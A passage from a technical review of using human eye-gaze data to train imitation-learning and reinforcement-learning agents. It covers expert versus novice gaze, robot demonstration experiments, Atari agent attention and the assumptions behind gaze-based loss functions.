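But experienced drivers can keep a car in its lane using peripheral vision alone, according to research that Kotseruba and Tsotsos cite. If a beginner has to look at the lane markings to stay between them, the markings will appear in the beginner's gaze map but not in the experienced driver's, even though both drivers use them.

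Experienced drivers still need to look at hazards. Drivers were slow to react to a car braking ahead when researchers forced them to rely on peripheral vision. An experienced driver's gaze should therefore be a good label for the hazards she checks, but a poor one for the information she needs to stay in her lane. She uses both kinds of information in the same few seconds of driving, so researchers can't separate them by choosing which clips to use.

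Familiarity can also make gaze less complete as supervision. Kotseruba and Tsotsos note that where people look depends partly on how well they know the route, and that "zoning out" is more common on familiar roads. If a driver doesn't look at a sign she passes every morning, we can't tell from her gaze whether she remembers it or isn't paying attention.

Years of driving experience are also an unreliable measure of skill. In the transport studies that Gegenfurtner and colleagues collected, which included pilots as well as drivers, experts averaged 12.5 years of experience and intermediates 12.7. Researchers recruiting demonstrators would do better to test how well candidates drive.

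### How skill affects the two inferences

The formula from the sandwich example can show the effect of becoming both more selective and less dependent on direct looks. Suppose again that a task involves 10 needed and 10 unneeded objects. A novice directs 30 per cent of her fixations to unneeded objects and never looks at 20 per cent of the needed ones. An expert directs only 10 per cent to unneeded objects, but she relies on peripheral vision or memory alone for half of the needed ones. These numbers are invented, and the example again assumes that a person fixates each object she looks at the same number of times.

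| Person | Fixations on unneeded objects | Needed objects never looked at | Looked at, so relevant | Not looked at, so irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 30% | 20% | 70% | 77% |
| Expert | 10% | 50% | 90% | 65% |

The expert's gaze is much better evidence than the novice's that an object matters, but it is worse for ruling objects out. With these numbers, it is worse for ruling them out whenever she skips more than about 28 per cent of the needed objects. Nobody seems to know what share experts skip in most tasks, and it probably depends on how familiar and difficult the situation is.

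This matters most for systems that use both inferences, such as Banayeeanzade and colleagues' gaze loss. Replacing novices with experts would improve the positive half of that training signal but might worsen the negative half. A loss that uses only the positive inference should benefit more reliably from expert gaze.

### Testing expert gaze against novice gaze

The evidence so far compares people, so it can't show whether expert or novice gaze would train a better policy. Training one policy on experts' actions and gaze and another on novices' actions and gaze wouldn't isolate the effect of gaze. The policy trained on experts would probably do better even if the gaze were useless, because it would have better actions to copy.

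To isolate the effect of gaze, researchers would need to keep the images and actions the same and swap only the gaze maps. This is difficult in driving, where a beginner and an expert soon have different views of the road. Asking the beginner to watch the expert's video would give both the same images, but people who only watch a drive look at different places than the driver does.

Chess problems would make this easier because experts and novices can study the same position and choose the same move. Researchers could then train two copies of a model on identical positions and answers, one with each group's gaze. Pairs of problems like Sheridan and Reingold's would make a good test, because changing one piece changes which part of the board the model should use. Researchers could also train a third copy without gaze to check whether either group's gaze helps.

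### What averaging does

People of similar skill don't all look at the same things. In Küchelmann and colleagues' easy puzzles, experts made an average of 60 per cent of their fixations on empty squares, but the standard deviation was 19 percentage points, so the average describes many attempts poorly. That spread seems to be across individual attempts, so it includes differences between puzzles as well as between players.

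Combining gaze from several experts partly cancels each person's tracker error and can fill gaps. If each of four experts independently fails to look at half of the needed objects, only about 6 per cent of those objects get no look from anyone. But experts' omissions are unlikely to be independent. If all four follow the lane markings with peripheral vision, the combined record will still omit the markings, and adding more experts won't help.

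Averaging gaze maps also weakens the signal at any location that only one person looked at. If one driver out of four notices a child behind a parked car, the child's location gets a quarter of the value it would have if all four had looked, although that fixation may be the most important in the recording. Taking the highest value from the four maps at each point would preserve the fixation, along with every stray glance.

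Blurred spots can also merge when researchers average gaze maps from different players. Suppose two equally good players watch different enemies in the same frame. If the distance between the enemies is less than twice the spot's standard deviation, the averaged map has a single peak halfway between them, where neither player was looking. That threshold is 2 degrees for AGIL's spot and about 30 pixels for the wide Atari spot. The Atari image is only 84 pixels across, so merging could happen often there.

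Researchers can avoid explicit averaging by pairing each person's recorded gaze with that person's own actions, but using predicted gaze brings the averaging back. A model trained on several people, and scored with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from their gaze maps, does best by predicting the average map whenever its inputs don't reveal whose gaze it is. If half the experts watch one enemy and half watch the other, the model will predict some attention to both. If the maps mark each fixation with a wide spot, it may predict the most attention in the gap between the enemies. Adding the person's identity to the inputs would let the model predict the two strategies separately.

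## Whether a machine needs what a person looks at

An accurate recording of a skilled demonstrator's gaze shows, at best, what a person needs to look at. A machine has different sensors and memory, so it may need other parts of the image.

### Differences in sensing and memory

Unlike people, most networks have no fovea to point at things. *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes how networks usually take in the whole image at once and apply the same amount of computation to every part. A gaze map adds no detail to that image and can only suggest which parts to use.

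Gaze can also save computation, which grows with the number of pixels. A road picture of 900 by 1,600 pixels takes over 1,800 times as much computation to process as the 28 by 28 pictures of digits that researchers used decades ago. Chuang and colleagues kept fine detail only around the predicted gaze point, which cut the computation for their robot's vision by 94 per cent. The policy also coped better with distractors in the background. The saving doesn't depend on whether gaze identifies causes, but a machine that sees sharply in only one place has to look in the right place, as people do.

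People and machines also differ in how much they remember. *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning* (Krauss and Yairi, 2025) cites evidence that people combine what they see over two to three seconds. People can also remember single facts for much longer. The networks that Krauss and Yairi trained to play Atari games received only the last four frames. In Seaquest, a submarine game with an oxygen gauge at the bottom of the screen, a player who has just checked the gauge can ignore it for a while. A network with four frames has to read the gauge whenever the oxygen level matters, including when the player is looking elsewhere.

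Robot policies usually receive the robot's joint angles along with the image, and those angles determine where the gripper is. A network playing a video game can find its own character only in the picture. In Space Invaders, Krauss and Yairi's model of human gaze mostly marks the attacking aliens and leaves out the player's cannon. The player presumably keeps track of the cannon from memory or peripheral vision, but the network can't play without seeing it.

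### How equipment changes where people look

People who demonstrate tasks to robots often hold a robot gripper, steer an arm by remote control or watch through a headset, so that the recording resembles what the robot will see and do. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots* (Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this equipment changes where people look. Sixteen people, about half of whom had never used such equipment, moved a fork or spoon to a cup or a knife rest. Eight used set-ups that changed what they moved, and the other eight used set-ups that changed what they saw. All sixteen also did the task with bare hands.

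| Set-up | Group | What the person moves | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare hands | Both | Own hands | The table, directly |
| Hand-held gripper | 1 | A robot gripper | The table, directly |
| Held arm | 1 | A jointed arm with a gripper | The table, directly |
| Remote-controlled arm | 1 | An arm that a second arm copies | The second arm, from a distance |
| Headset, ordinary view | 2 | Own hands | Video from the person's own viewpoint |
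| Headset, view from above | 2 | Own hands | Video from a camera over the table |

Half of each group took the set-ups in reverse order, and everyone practised until they could do the task without dropping anything. Ishida and colleagues then measured whether people's gaze was nearer to the task object or to the gripper (or the hand, if there was no gripper). The task object was the fork or spoon during picking and the cup or knife rest during placing. For *N* episodes, the score is

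$$\text{GCR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\big(\bar d_k(\text{gaze, object}) < \bar d_k(\text{gaze, gripper})\big)$$

where *d̄* is the average distance in the image over an episode and 𝕀 is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0.75 means that gaze was nearer to the object in three quarters of the episodes.

The score is crude because an episode counts the same whether gaze was slightly or much nearer to the object. During placing, the fork is in the gripper, so a look at the fork counts as a look at the gripper, even if the person is checking how the fork lines up with the cup. This may partly explain why both groups scored lower for placing than for picking.

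People looked towards the gripper more when steering the remote-controlled arm. They scored significantly lower for picking than in the group's other three set-ups, and lower for placing than with bare hands or the held arm. The other group scored lower with the view from above than with the ordinary headset view. Ishida and colleagues think that people have to watch the remote-controlled arm because it isn't part of their body and they can't feel where it is. This fits the kitchen studies, in which tea makers rarely looked at their own hands.

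In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 people collected rocks with a simulated lunar robot. They shifted their gaze between the main areas of interest about 50 times a minute while steering the arm with a joystick. The rate fell to about 28 when they only selected a rock or a place to put it, by looking at it and pressing a button, and the arm moved on its own. The way people control a robot therefore affects how often they shift their gaze, but these rates don't show whether it also affects how much they look at the gripper.

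Ishida and colleagues also told people to look at the fork or spoon while picking it up, and at the cup or knife rest while placing it. This moved gaze towards those objects in both groups, but people always did the instructed episodes after the uninstructed ones, so practice may account for some of the change. The headset group rated the task more demanding with the instruction.

Gaze is supposed to reveal what matters without anyone having to specify it. With the instruction, the researchers decided what mattered and the demonstrator only pointed to it with her eyes. That could still be a quick way to mark the fork in every frame, since labelling the objects and grippers by hand took about six hours for each participant.

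### Training a robot on each kind of gaze

Ishida and colleagues then trained policies to pick up the fork and put it in the cup. They trained every policy on the same images and movements, which they had recorded with the remote-controlled arm, and varied only the gaze. Testing expert gaze against novice gaze would need the same kind of comparison.

The researchers trained a separate model to predict gaze for each of the first group's four set-ups, then used these models to predict gaze for the images from the remote-controlled arm. They kept each training image clear around the predicted gaze point and blended the rest with a fractal pattern. After training, the policy ran on ordinary images and joint positions, without gaze. This method relies on the negative inference, because the policy can learn little about anything the pattern hides.

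The table shows successes out of 16 trials. The trials in the last two columns also included distractor objects that were absent from the training recordings.

| Source of gaze | Picking | Placing | Picking, distractors | Placing, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 7 | 15 | 3 | 6 |
| Bare hands | 12 | 16 | 11 | 13 |
| Hand-held gripper | 12 | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| Held arm | 6 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
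| Remote-controlled arm | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Gaze from bare-handed demonstrations raised success in all four columns. Gaze from demonstrations with the remote-controlled arm lowered it in all four, and the policy never picked up the fork.

With 16 trials per cell, some of these differences could be luck. If bare-handed gaze made no difference, a gap as large as 12 successes against 7 would occur about 15 per cent of the time (by Fisher's exact test). The gains are clearer with distractors, where luck would produce gaps this large about 1 per cent of the time for picking and 3 per cent for placing. The harm from gaze recorded with the remote-controlled arm is clear without distractors, but with them the policy without gaze also did badly, so the difference could easily be luck. These percentages don't account for variation between training runs, and a policy retrained on the same data might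 do better or worse.

Ishida and colleagues suggest two explanations for the harm. The first is that gaze on the gripper adds nothing because the robot's joint sensors already show where the gripper is, whereas the policy can find the fork only in the image. The second is that gaze may be harder to predict when it moves between several things, so the clear area would often be in the wrong place.

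Gaze on the gripper would be useless because of the joint sensors, and it would be worse than no gaze because the fractal pattern removes information during training. If the predicted gaze is on the gripper while the fork is some distance away, the pattern partly hides the fork. A method that encouraged attention to the gripper without hiding anything might have done much less damage.

The difference in cameras may also have contributed. The gaze models learned from video recorded by the demonstrators' glasses, and people using the remote-controlled arm watched it from a distance, but the policy used the robot's own camera. A model trained on the distant view may have predicted gaze badly on the robot's images. Measuring how far each model's predictions fell from the fork, the cup and the gripper in those images would help to separate these explanations.

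The results for the hand-held gripper are also hard to explain. Gaze from people using it was as good as bare-handed gaze for picking, but much worse than no gaze for placing. Yet Ishida and colleagues report no significant difference between where people looked with the gripper and with bare hands. The difference may have been too small to detect with eight people, or the score may not have captured it.

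The experiment covered a single task with a few household objects. The researchers didn't train a policy on the instructed gaze, so we don't know whether telling operators where to look would have prevented the harm. Remote control doesn't always make gaze unhelpful, since other robots have benefited from gaze recorded on their camera feeds. But the experiment is good evidence that gaze can reflect the demands of the equipment as well as the task.

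### What game-playing agents attend to

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and learns which ones bring reward, such as points in a game. The agent needs no human demonstrations or gaze data, so what it attends to shows what a machine learns to use on its own. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared the attention of such agents with human gaze in six Atari games.

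To find out what an agent was using, they blurred a small area of the picture and measured how much its network's output changed:

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(\Phi(I,i,j)) \big\rVert^2$$

Here *I* is the picture, Φ(*I*, *i*, *j*) is the same picture blurred around pixel (*i*, *j*), and πᵤ is the network's output just before it is converted into action probabilities. If *S* is large, the agent's choice depends on the blurred area. Computing *S* across the picture gives an attention map.

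Agents reach positions in the game that human players never did, so there is no recorded gaze for those screens. Guo and colleagues used gaze predicted by a model trained on the Atari-HEAD dataset, whose players could pause the game. On recordings the model hadn't seen, its predicted gaze maps had a correlation of 0.56 with the recorded gaze, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

Training raised the average correlation between the agents' maps and the human maps from 0.17 to 0.32, which is still modest. Untrained networks already respond to conspicuous things, which people also tend to look at.

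How far ahead an agent plans also affected the similarity. A setting called the discount factor, γ, determines how much an agent values later rewards. A point *t* steps away is worth γᵗ points now, so a point 100 steps away is worth almost nothing when γ is 0.9, 0.37 points when it is 0.99 (the usual setting), and 0.99 points when it is 0.9999.

The agents' attention was most like people's at a discount factor of 0.9. In Breakout, an agent with this setting attended mainly to the ball, while one with 0.9999 attended to the display of remaining lives. In Seaquest, agents with the higher settings attended to the oxygen gauge. People rarely look at these displays because they can remember what they show and check them now and then. The gauge still matters, since the player loses a life when the oxygen runs out.

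Planning further ahead didn't generally improve the score. Agents with γ at 0.9 scored 15 per cent more than agents with the usual setting in Seaquest and 18 per cent more in Ms. Pac-Man, while those with γ at 0.9999 did poorly. Guo and colleagues suggest that being short-sighted helps an agent deal with urgent threats. These agents did better when they gave the oxygen gauge less weight, but that doesn't show the gauge is a distraction in general.

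### Similarity and skill

As agents' attention became more human-like during training, their scores also rose, with an average correlation of 0.81 between score and similarity to human attention. Guo and colleagues suggest using human attention to guide agents early in training. This may help, but the correlation is weak evidence that it would.

Training both improves the score and changes attention, so the two would change together even if neither affected the other. Skill could also affect attention. As an agent learns to hit the ball, its choices come to depend on where the ball is, so blurring the ball has a large effect on them. Guo and colleagues calculated each game's correlation from ten stages of training, and these correlations can't distinguish between the possibilities.

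They also compared the agents' attention with a map of whatever was moving, which can be made without an eye tracker. The table shows how closely the score followed each kind of similarity.

| Game | Similarity to human gaze and score | Similarity to motion map and score |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Freeway | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Frostbite | 0.79 | −0.09 |
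| Seaquest | 0.82 | −0.12 |

In the first three games, similarity to the motion map correlated with the score almost as strongly as similarity to human gaze did. Gaze had a clear advantage only in Frostbite and Seaquest, and the Frostbite result is fragile. When Guo and colleagues used recorded fixations instead of predicted gaze, one measure of similarity correlated with the score at −0.46 and another at 0.34, and neither correlation was significant.

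Attending to the right thing isn't enough for skill. The sixth game, Montezuma's Revenge, isn't in the table because the agents never scored a point, but their attention still became more human-like during training. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the agents' attention was more like people's just before the agents lost a life than at other times. In one example, the agent attended to the approaching ghost, as a person would, and ran into it anyway.

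Guo and colleagues also compared agents trained with different algorithms, and the better ones again tended to attend more like people, with an average correlation of 0.63. This makes training time a less likely explanation, but skill could still cause the similarity. A network's design also affects how closely its attention matches people's. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, trained four networks to caption the same pictures and compared their attention with the gaze of 49 people. The networks' similarity to people was 81 to 89 per cent of people's similarity to each other with one design for the part that writes the caption, and 47 to 74 per cent with another.

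*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared 84 networks with maps of what people considered important in a photograph. The maps came from mouse clicks, not gaze. More accurate networks were more like people up to a point, then less. A network that was right 85.8 per cent of the time was no more human-like than one that was right 63 per cent of the time. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports the same reversal in a larger set of networks.

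The most accurate networks may be using real information that people overlook, or they may be using backgrounds and watermarks that happen to go with the right answer in these photographs. In the second case, human maps could correct them. To test this, Fel and colleagues trained four networks to match the human maps, and the networks became more accurate as well as more human-like. This is better evidence than any of the correlations because the researchers changed what the networks attended to and then measured their accuracy. But people made those maps by deliberately marking what mattered, so the result may not apply to gaze.

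### Playing with part of the picture

Krauss and Yairi tested more directly whether agents can play using only what people look at. They made two kinds of mask for six Atari games, each keeping about 16 per cent of the information in the picture. One kind kept the places where a model predicted that people had looked over the previous three seconds. The other kept whatever a network needed to predict the player's next action, whether or not the player looked at it. They then trained agents that received only the masked picture.

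| What the agent received | Average score relative to the full picture |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| What predicted human actions | 1.10 |
| Everything except what predicted human actions | 0.68 |
| Where people looked | 0.52 |

The 10 per cent gain from the action-based masks could be chance, but the masks did no obvious harm. This suggests that agents can play these games with roughly the information that people use. The gaze-based masks therefore did poorly more because gaze leaves out information that people use without looking at it than because people and machines differ. In Enduro, a racing game, the gaze model mostly marked the distant road, while the action-based map also included the player's own car.

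The gaze-based masks removed everything outside the selected area, which is an especially harsh way to use gaze. Krauss and Yairi acknowledge that a softer mask, or giving the agent a gaze map as an extra input, might work better.

They also found signs that agents use more of the picture than people do. When they restricted the information available for predicting the next action, accuracy fell about twice as much for agents' actions as for human ones, although the difference varied greatly between games. An agent may be able to play using only the information that people use, but play differently or better when it has more.

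### Machines that choose where to look

A machine with a fovea might need to look where people look because, like them, it would see only a small area sharply at a time. Wang and colleagues built a network that examines an image through a series of small, sharp views and decides where to look next. They trained it to recognize objects, without gaze data, and it often looked at much the same places as people, including faces and hands. *Gaze on the Prize* (2025) likewise describes a method for learning attention from reward without human gaze.

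The resemblance may not extend to fast tasks. In *CR-Eyes*, Lorenz, Konzack and colleagues (2026) gave an Atari agent a small window that it could move between 25 positions, and a memory of its last four views. Maps of where it looked were fairly similar to human ones early in the game, but the order in which it looked at things was not, and it regularly missed approaching enemies. One reason may be that it had no peripheral vision.

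Agents that see the whole screen don't need human gaze data to play Atari games well. Lorenz and colleagues cite a score of 441,763 in Asterix for an agent called Dreamer, compared with 135,000 for the players in Atari-HEAD. Dreamer also outscored them in Seaquest, though not in H.E.R.O. Human gaze might still help an agent learn faster.

### Is being looked at enough?

Like Saran and colleagues, Guo and colleagues hold that human gaze on something is sufficient but not necessary for it to be important. The evidence supports the claim that gaze isn't necessary. Players need the oxygen gauge and the cannon even when they aren't looking at them, and a network with little memory needs them in the picture more often than a person does.

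A machine doesn't always need to see what a person looks at. People sometimes look at things they don't need, such as a pair of pliers on the table where they're making a sandwich. They also need to see some things that a machine doesn't. An operator steering a robot arm has to watch the gripper because she can't feel it, but the robot's joint sensors already supply its position. Gaze is better evidence that a machine needs to see something if the machine can't get the information another way.

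Guo and colleagues chose one of their measures, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, to avoid penalizing agents for attending to more than people look at. It still does so to some extent, because each attention map must sum to 1, so attention to one place leaves less for the others. Suppose a player looks only at one ghost and follows a second from the corner of her eye. An agent that attends only to the first ghost gets a perfect divergence of 0. An agent that divides its attention equally between the two gets log 2, or about 0.69, so it counts as less human-like even though it attends to both ghosts the player is tracking.

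## How gaze losses work and what they assume

Even if gaze marks exactly the places a network needs to use, training on it helps only if the network's decisions come to depend on those places. Researchers have built gaze into networks in several ways, which make different assumptions about the places the person didn't look at.

### Gaze as an input or a second task

Most of these policies process the image with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across it. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called activations, that show how strongly it responds at each place. AGIL has one stack of these layers for the current frame and another for the copy darkened by the gaze map, and it averages their outputs. Zhang and colleagues explain the benefit with frames from Seaquest that have two identical enemies near the player's submarine. Convolutional layers respond to both enemies in the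 same way, but the player's gaze shows which one the player is dealing with.

AGIL predicts its gaze map from the game's images, so the map can't contain a choice that the images don't reveal. The map may help partly because the gaze model receives four frames and the policy only one, so the map can add information about movement. AGIL keeps the full frame and therefore requires neither inference, but nothing in its training discourages the network from using a brake lamp.

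Dropout is a common technique that sets some activations to zero at random during training, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. *Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) made the chance of dropping an activation depend on gaze. The network always keeps activations at the brightest point of the gaze map and keeps those in dark areas 30 per cent of the time. When it drops a location, it drops the activations of all filters there together.

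When the trained policy drives, it multiplies each activation by the probability of keeping it, rather than dropping activations at random. It does this after each of the first two convolutional layers, so a signal from a dark part of the gaze map gets through at roughly 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of its normal strength. This is a softened form of the negative inference. It also means that the policy needs a gaze map whenever it runs.

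Bera, Goecks and colleagues (2021), in *Gaze-Informed Multi-Objective Imitation Learning from Human Demonstrations*, used gaze as a prediction target. Their network, GRIL, flies a simulated drone through a forest towards a truck. It predicts the pilot's joystick movements and where the pilot was looking, both from the same 128 internal features. The loss is a weighted sum of the two predictions' squared errors. Bera and colleagues argue that features that must support both predictions are more likely to be relevant.

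This is a loose form of the positive inference. It doesn't rule anything out, and in the driving example it could even strengthen the wrong feature. The lamp is on while the driver brakes for a red light, which is also when she looks at the light, so the lamp helps predict both her gaze and her braking. Predicting a single point can also miss everything the pilot looked at. If the pilot looks at a tree on the left in half of a set of similar frames and at the truck on the right in the other half, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the empty point midway between them.

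### Losses that compare two maps

A gaze loss usually compares the gaze map with a map from inside the network. Saran and colleagues combine the activations of the last convolutional layer into one number *f* for each place. They then apply a softmax, which converts these numbers into shares that add up to 1:

$$f'_{ij} = \frac{e^{f_{ij}}}{\sum_{k,l} e^{f_{kl}}}$$

With a gaze map *g* that also adds up to 1, their coverage loss is

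$$\text{CGL} = \sum_{i,j} g_{ij}\,\log\frac{g_{ij}+\epsilon}{f'_{ij}+\epsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A place where the person didn't look has *g* = 0, so its term in the sum is zero. Saran and colleagues conclude that the loss has "no penalty" for activations there.

But the shares have to add up to 1, as in Guo and colleagues' comparison of agents with people, so a response elsewhere still has a cost. Ignoring ε, the effect on the loss of slightly raising one activation is

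$$\frac{\partial\,\text{CGL}}{\partial f_{ij}} = f'_{ij} - g_{ij}$$

Where the person didn't look, the right-hand side is the network's share, which is positive, so training lowers the response there, most of all where it is strongest. The loss is minimized only when the network's map equals the gaze map, so it relies on both inferences, although Saran and colleagues wanted only the positive one. This probably explains why the loss partly relieves causal confusion.

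Banayeeanzade and colleagues use both inferences openly in GABRIL. They average the size of all the filters' activations at each place, ignoring plus and minus signs, then apply a softmax and enlarge the result to the size of the image. If ψ(*o*) stands for the activations that an image *o* produces and φ for these steps, the loss over *N* images is

$$\mathcal{L}_{GP} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\lVert \phi(\psi(o_i)) - g_i \big\rVert_F^2$$

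where *M* is the number of pixels. This is the average squared difference between the two maps.

In GABRIL's published formula, the network's map adds up to 1 before it is enlarged, while the gaze map is 1 at its brightest point, so the two generally can't match. In the earlier worked example, the traffic light had a brightness of 1, the pedestrian 0.39 and the point in mid-jump 0.25. If each fills one cell of the network's grid, the squared error is smallest when their shares of the network's map are about 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04. The coverage loss is smallest at 0.61, 0.24 and 0.15. GABRIL's loss therefore gives more weight than the coverage loss to whatever the person looked at most, and less to things she looked at briefly.

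Vision-language-action models are mostly transformers, which cut the image into patches and compute how much weight each part of the input gives to the others. Pani and colleagues apply a gaze loss to some of these weights. The model compares *Q*, a summary of the verbal instruction, with *K*, a description of each image patch, and a softmax turns the results into weights *S*:

$$S = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}} = \lambda \sum_j G_j \log \frac{G_j}{S_j}$$

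Here *G*ⱼ is the share of the gaze map that falls on patch *j*, *d* is the length of the list of numbers that describes each patch, and λ sets the strength of the gaze loss. Apart from ε and λ, this is the same as the coverage loss, so it relies on the same two inferences. The softness in what Pani and colleagues call soft supervision comes from λ. In their tests, a λ of 0.001 worked best, and a λ of 10 was worse than using no gaze.

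### One frame with two relevant objects

Suppose a driver looks at a red traffic light while watching a cyclist from the corner of her eye. Both affect what she does next. The frame has four patches, which show the light, the cyclist, a lit brake lamp and some sky. A narrow gaze map is 1 at the light and 0 everywhere else.

For simplicity, this example assumes that the network responds to each patch with either 0 or 1. A patch's share is its response divided by the total. The last column of the table adds a hypothetical loss that actually penalizes only neglect. It ignores shares and averages the squared amount by which each response falls short of the gaze map.

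| Network responds to | Coverage loss | GABRIL's squared error | Neglect only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light and cyclist | 0.69 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Light and lamp | 0.69 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Light, cyclist and lamp | 1.10 | 0.167 | 0 |
| Lamp | 36 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The coverage loss and the squared error penalize responses to the cyclist and the lamp equally. The neglect-only loss penalizes neither, so the network can keep responding to the cyclist but can also use the lamp. Any loss based only on this gaze map must treat the two responses the same way, because the map is 0 at both places. A wider spot would help if the cyclist were close to the light, and a map covering more frames would help if the driver had looked at him recently.

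Training also includes the action loss, which wrongly favors the lamp over the cyclist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that responding to the cyclist lowers the action loss by 0.1, while responding to the lamp lowers it by 0.5 because the lamp predicts braking well. If the coverage loss has a weight of 0.3, responding to either one adds 0.3 × 0.69 ≈ 0.21 to the total loss. The total loss is then lowest when the network responds only to the lamp. With a weight above about 0.72, it is lowest when the network responds to neither.

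Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze Supervision for Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents*, compare the network's outputs instead of its map. They blur the places the driver looked at in one copy of each image and everything else in another. Their contrastive loss is zero only if blurring the places the driver looked at changes the output by at least a set margin more than blurring the rest does. They state outright that places the driver didn't look at "do not contain information that would change the driving decision".

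In the example, one of the copies blurs the cyclist and the lamp together, so this loss can't separate them either. The loss also limits the lamp's influence only relative to the light's. If blurring the light changes the output by 5 units, blurring everything else changes it by 3, and the margin is 1, the loss is zero and the network can keep using the lamp.

Biswas and colleagues' gaze maps each combine 15 seconds of gaze, which makes them less likely to miss something relevant. But a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 200 metres in that time, so a map may also mark places where the driver saw something that is no longer there.

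### GABRIL's proof of robustness

Banayeeanzade and colleagues support their loss with a proof. They divide whatever produces an image into causal factors *s*, such as the colour of the traffic light, and confounders *t*, such as the brake lamp. A policy is robust if changing the confounders by hand, while leaving the causal factors alone, doesn't change how it acts. They assume that the demonstrator's gaze *g* is unaffected by confounders in the same way:

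$$P(g \mid \text{do}(s,t)) = P(g \mid \text{do}(s,t'))$$

"Do" means that someone sets the factors deliberately instead of waiting for them to occur. According to the proposition, the policy is robust if this assumption holds, the network's map φ(ψ(*o*)) equals the gaze map, and φ is invertible, meaning that the activations can be worked out from the map they produced.

Switching the lamp on or off doesn't change the distribution of gaze maps. Since φ is invertible, the activations depend only on the gaze map. The policy chooses its action from the activations, so the action also depends only on the gaze map. Switching the lamp therefore doesn't change the distribution of actions.

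These conditions are too strong for a useful policy. A driver may look at a traffic light the same way whether it is red or green. A policy whose action depends only on the gaze map would then have to take the same action at both. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that robustness isn't enough, since a policy that always does the same thing is also robust. They want the activations to contain more than the gaze map does, so they use a φ that isn't invertible.

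Suppose one filter has an activation of 2 for a red light and 0 for a green light, and another has the reverse. Their average is 1 for both colours, so the map is the same but the policy can still distinguish them. Nor does matching the gaze map guarantee that the policy ignores the lamp. An activation at the traffic light's position can depend on the lamp if the filters there cover enough of the picture, and a faint activation at the lamp can still affect the action if later layers amplify it.

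The assumption about gaze also fails when a confounder distracts the driver. If the driver glances at the lamp when it comes on, the loss strengthens the network's response to the lamp.

Even with ideal gaze, the proof requires the two maps to match after someone has switched the lamp. The training data contains hardly any frames in which the lamp and the braking do not correspond, so a good match in training is weak evidence that the maps match in such frames.

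Some confounders aren't confined to one part of the image. If a policy receives several frames at once, changes between the frames show whether the car is already slowing down, and these changes are as visible at the traffic light as anywhere else. The policy can then learn simply to repeat the previous action, which researchers call the copycat problem. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say their method isn't designed to address it.

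### Does a matching map mean matching use?

*CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses "alignment" for how well a network's attention map fits the right places, and "faithfulness" for how much that attention influences the decision. A loss that compares the attention map with a gaze map trains alignment, and researchers often cite better alignment as evidence that the method works. In *Gaze-VLM* (Pani and Yang, 2025), a gaze loss raised the share of a model's ten most attended patches that fell within the human gaze map from 42 to 68 per cent. The paper calls alignment a key factor in the model's better performance. But the loss trained the model to match the gaze map, so the rise doesn't show that the model's answers depended on those patches.

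A network can match the gaze map while using other information to choose its actions. In the robot model that Pani and Yang use, the part that produces movements can attend directly to any image patch, and the gaze loss doesn't act on those attention weights. Image patches also exchange information before the last layer, so the patch with the traffic light may contain information about the lamp by the time it reaches that layer. In Saran and colleagues' network, a few filters that respond strongly at the gaze point may be enough to match the map, while the policy uses other filters.

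Research on text has found that attention can change without changing the decision. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) searched for attention weights very different from those that trained text classifiers had learned. They found some that focused on entirely different words but gave almost the same prediction.

*Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) objects that Jain and Wallace altered the weights separately from the rest of the network, which normally computes them. It reports that it is difficult to train a network to produce such misleading weights consistently across a set of examples. In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith also altered the weights of trained text classifiers. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to what matters for a prediction, and that rankings based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to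 each weight, were sometimes better.

The objection gives some support to gaze losses, because they train the whole network and don't overwrite its attention afterwards. If networks have trouble learning attention that is unrelated to their decisions, changing their attention should often change their decisions too. But a robot model with separate attention for its movements has more ways than a simple text classifier to change its attention without changing its decisions.

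In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested the link between maps and performance in images. In one experiment, networks had to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays taken from two views, front to back and back to front. In the training set, 90 per cent of the pneumonia cases came from one view, and in the test set most came from the other. A network could therefore do well in training by recognizing the view, but it would then do badly in the test. Boxes marked the areas that showed the pneumonia.

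The researchers compared several ways of making networks rely on the boxed areas. GradMask penalizes the output's sensitivity to pixels outside the boxes. ActDiff shuffles the pixels outside the boxes and penalizes any change this makes to the network's internal features. A third method trains only on the shuffled images.

The table gives the chance that the network ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing. Overlap is the area shared by the boxes and the pixels the output is most sensitive to, divided by the total area they cover together.

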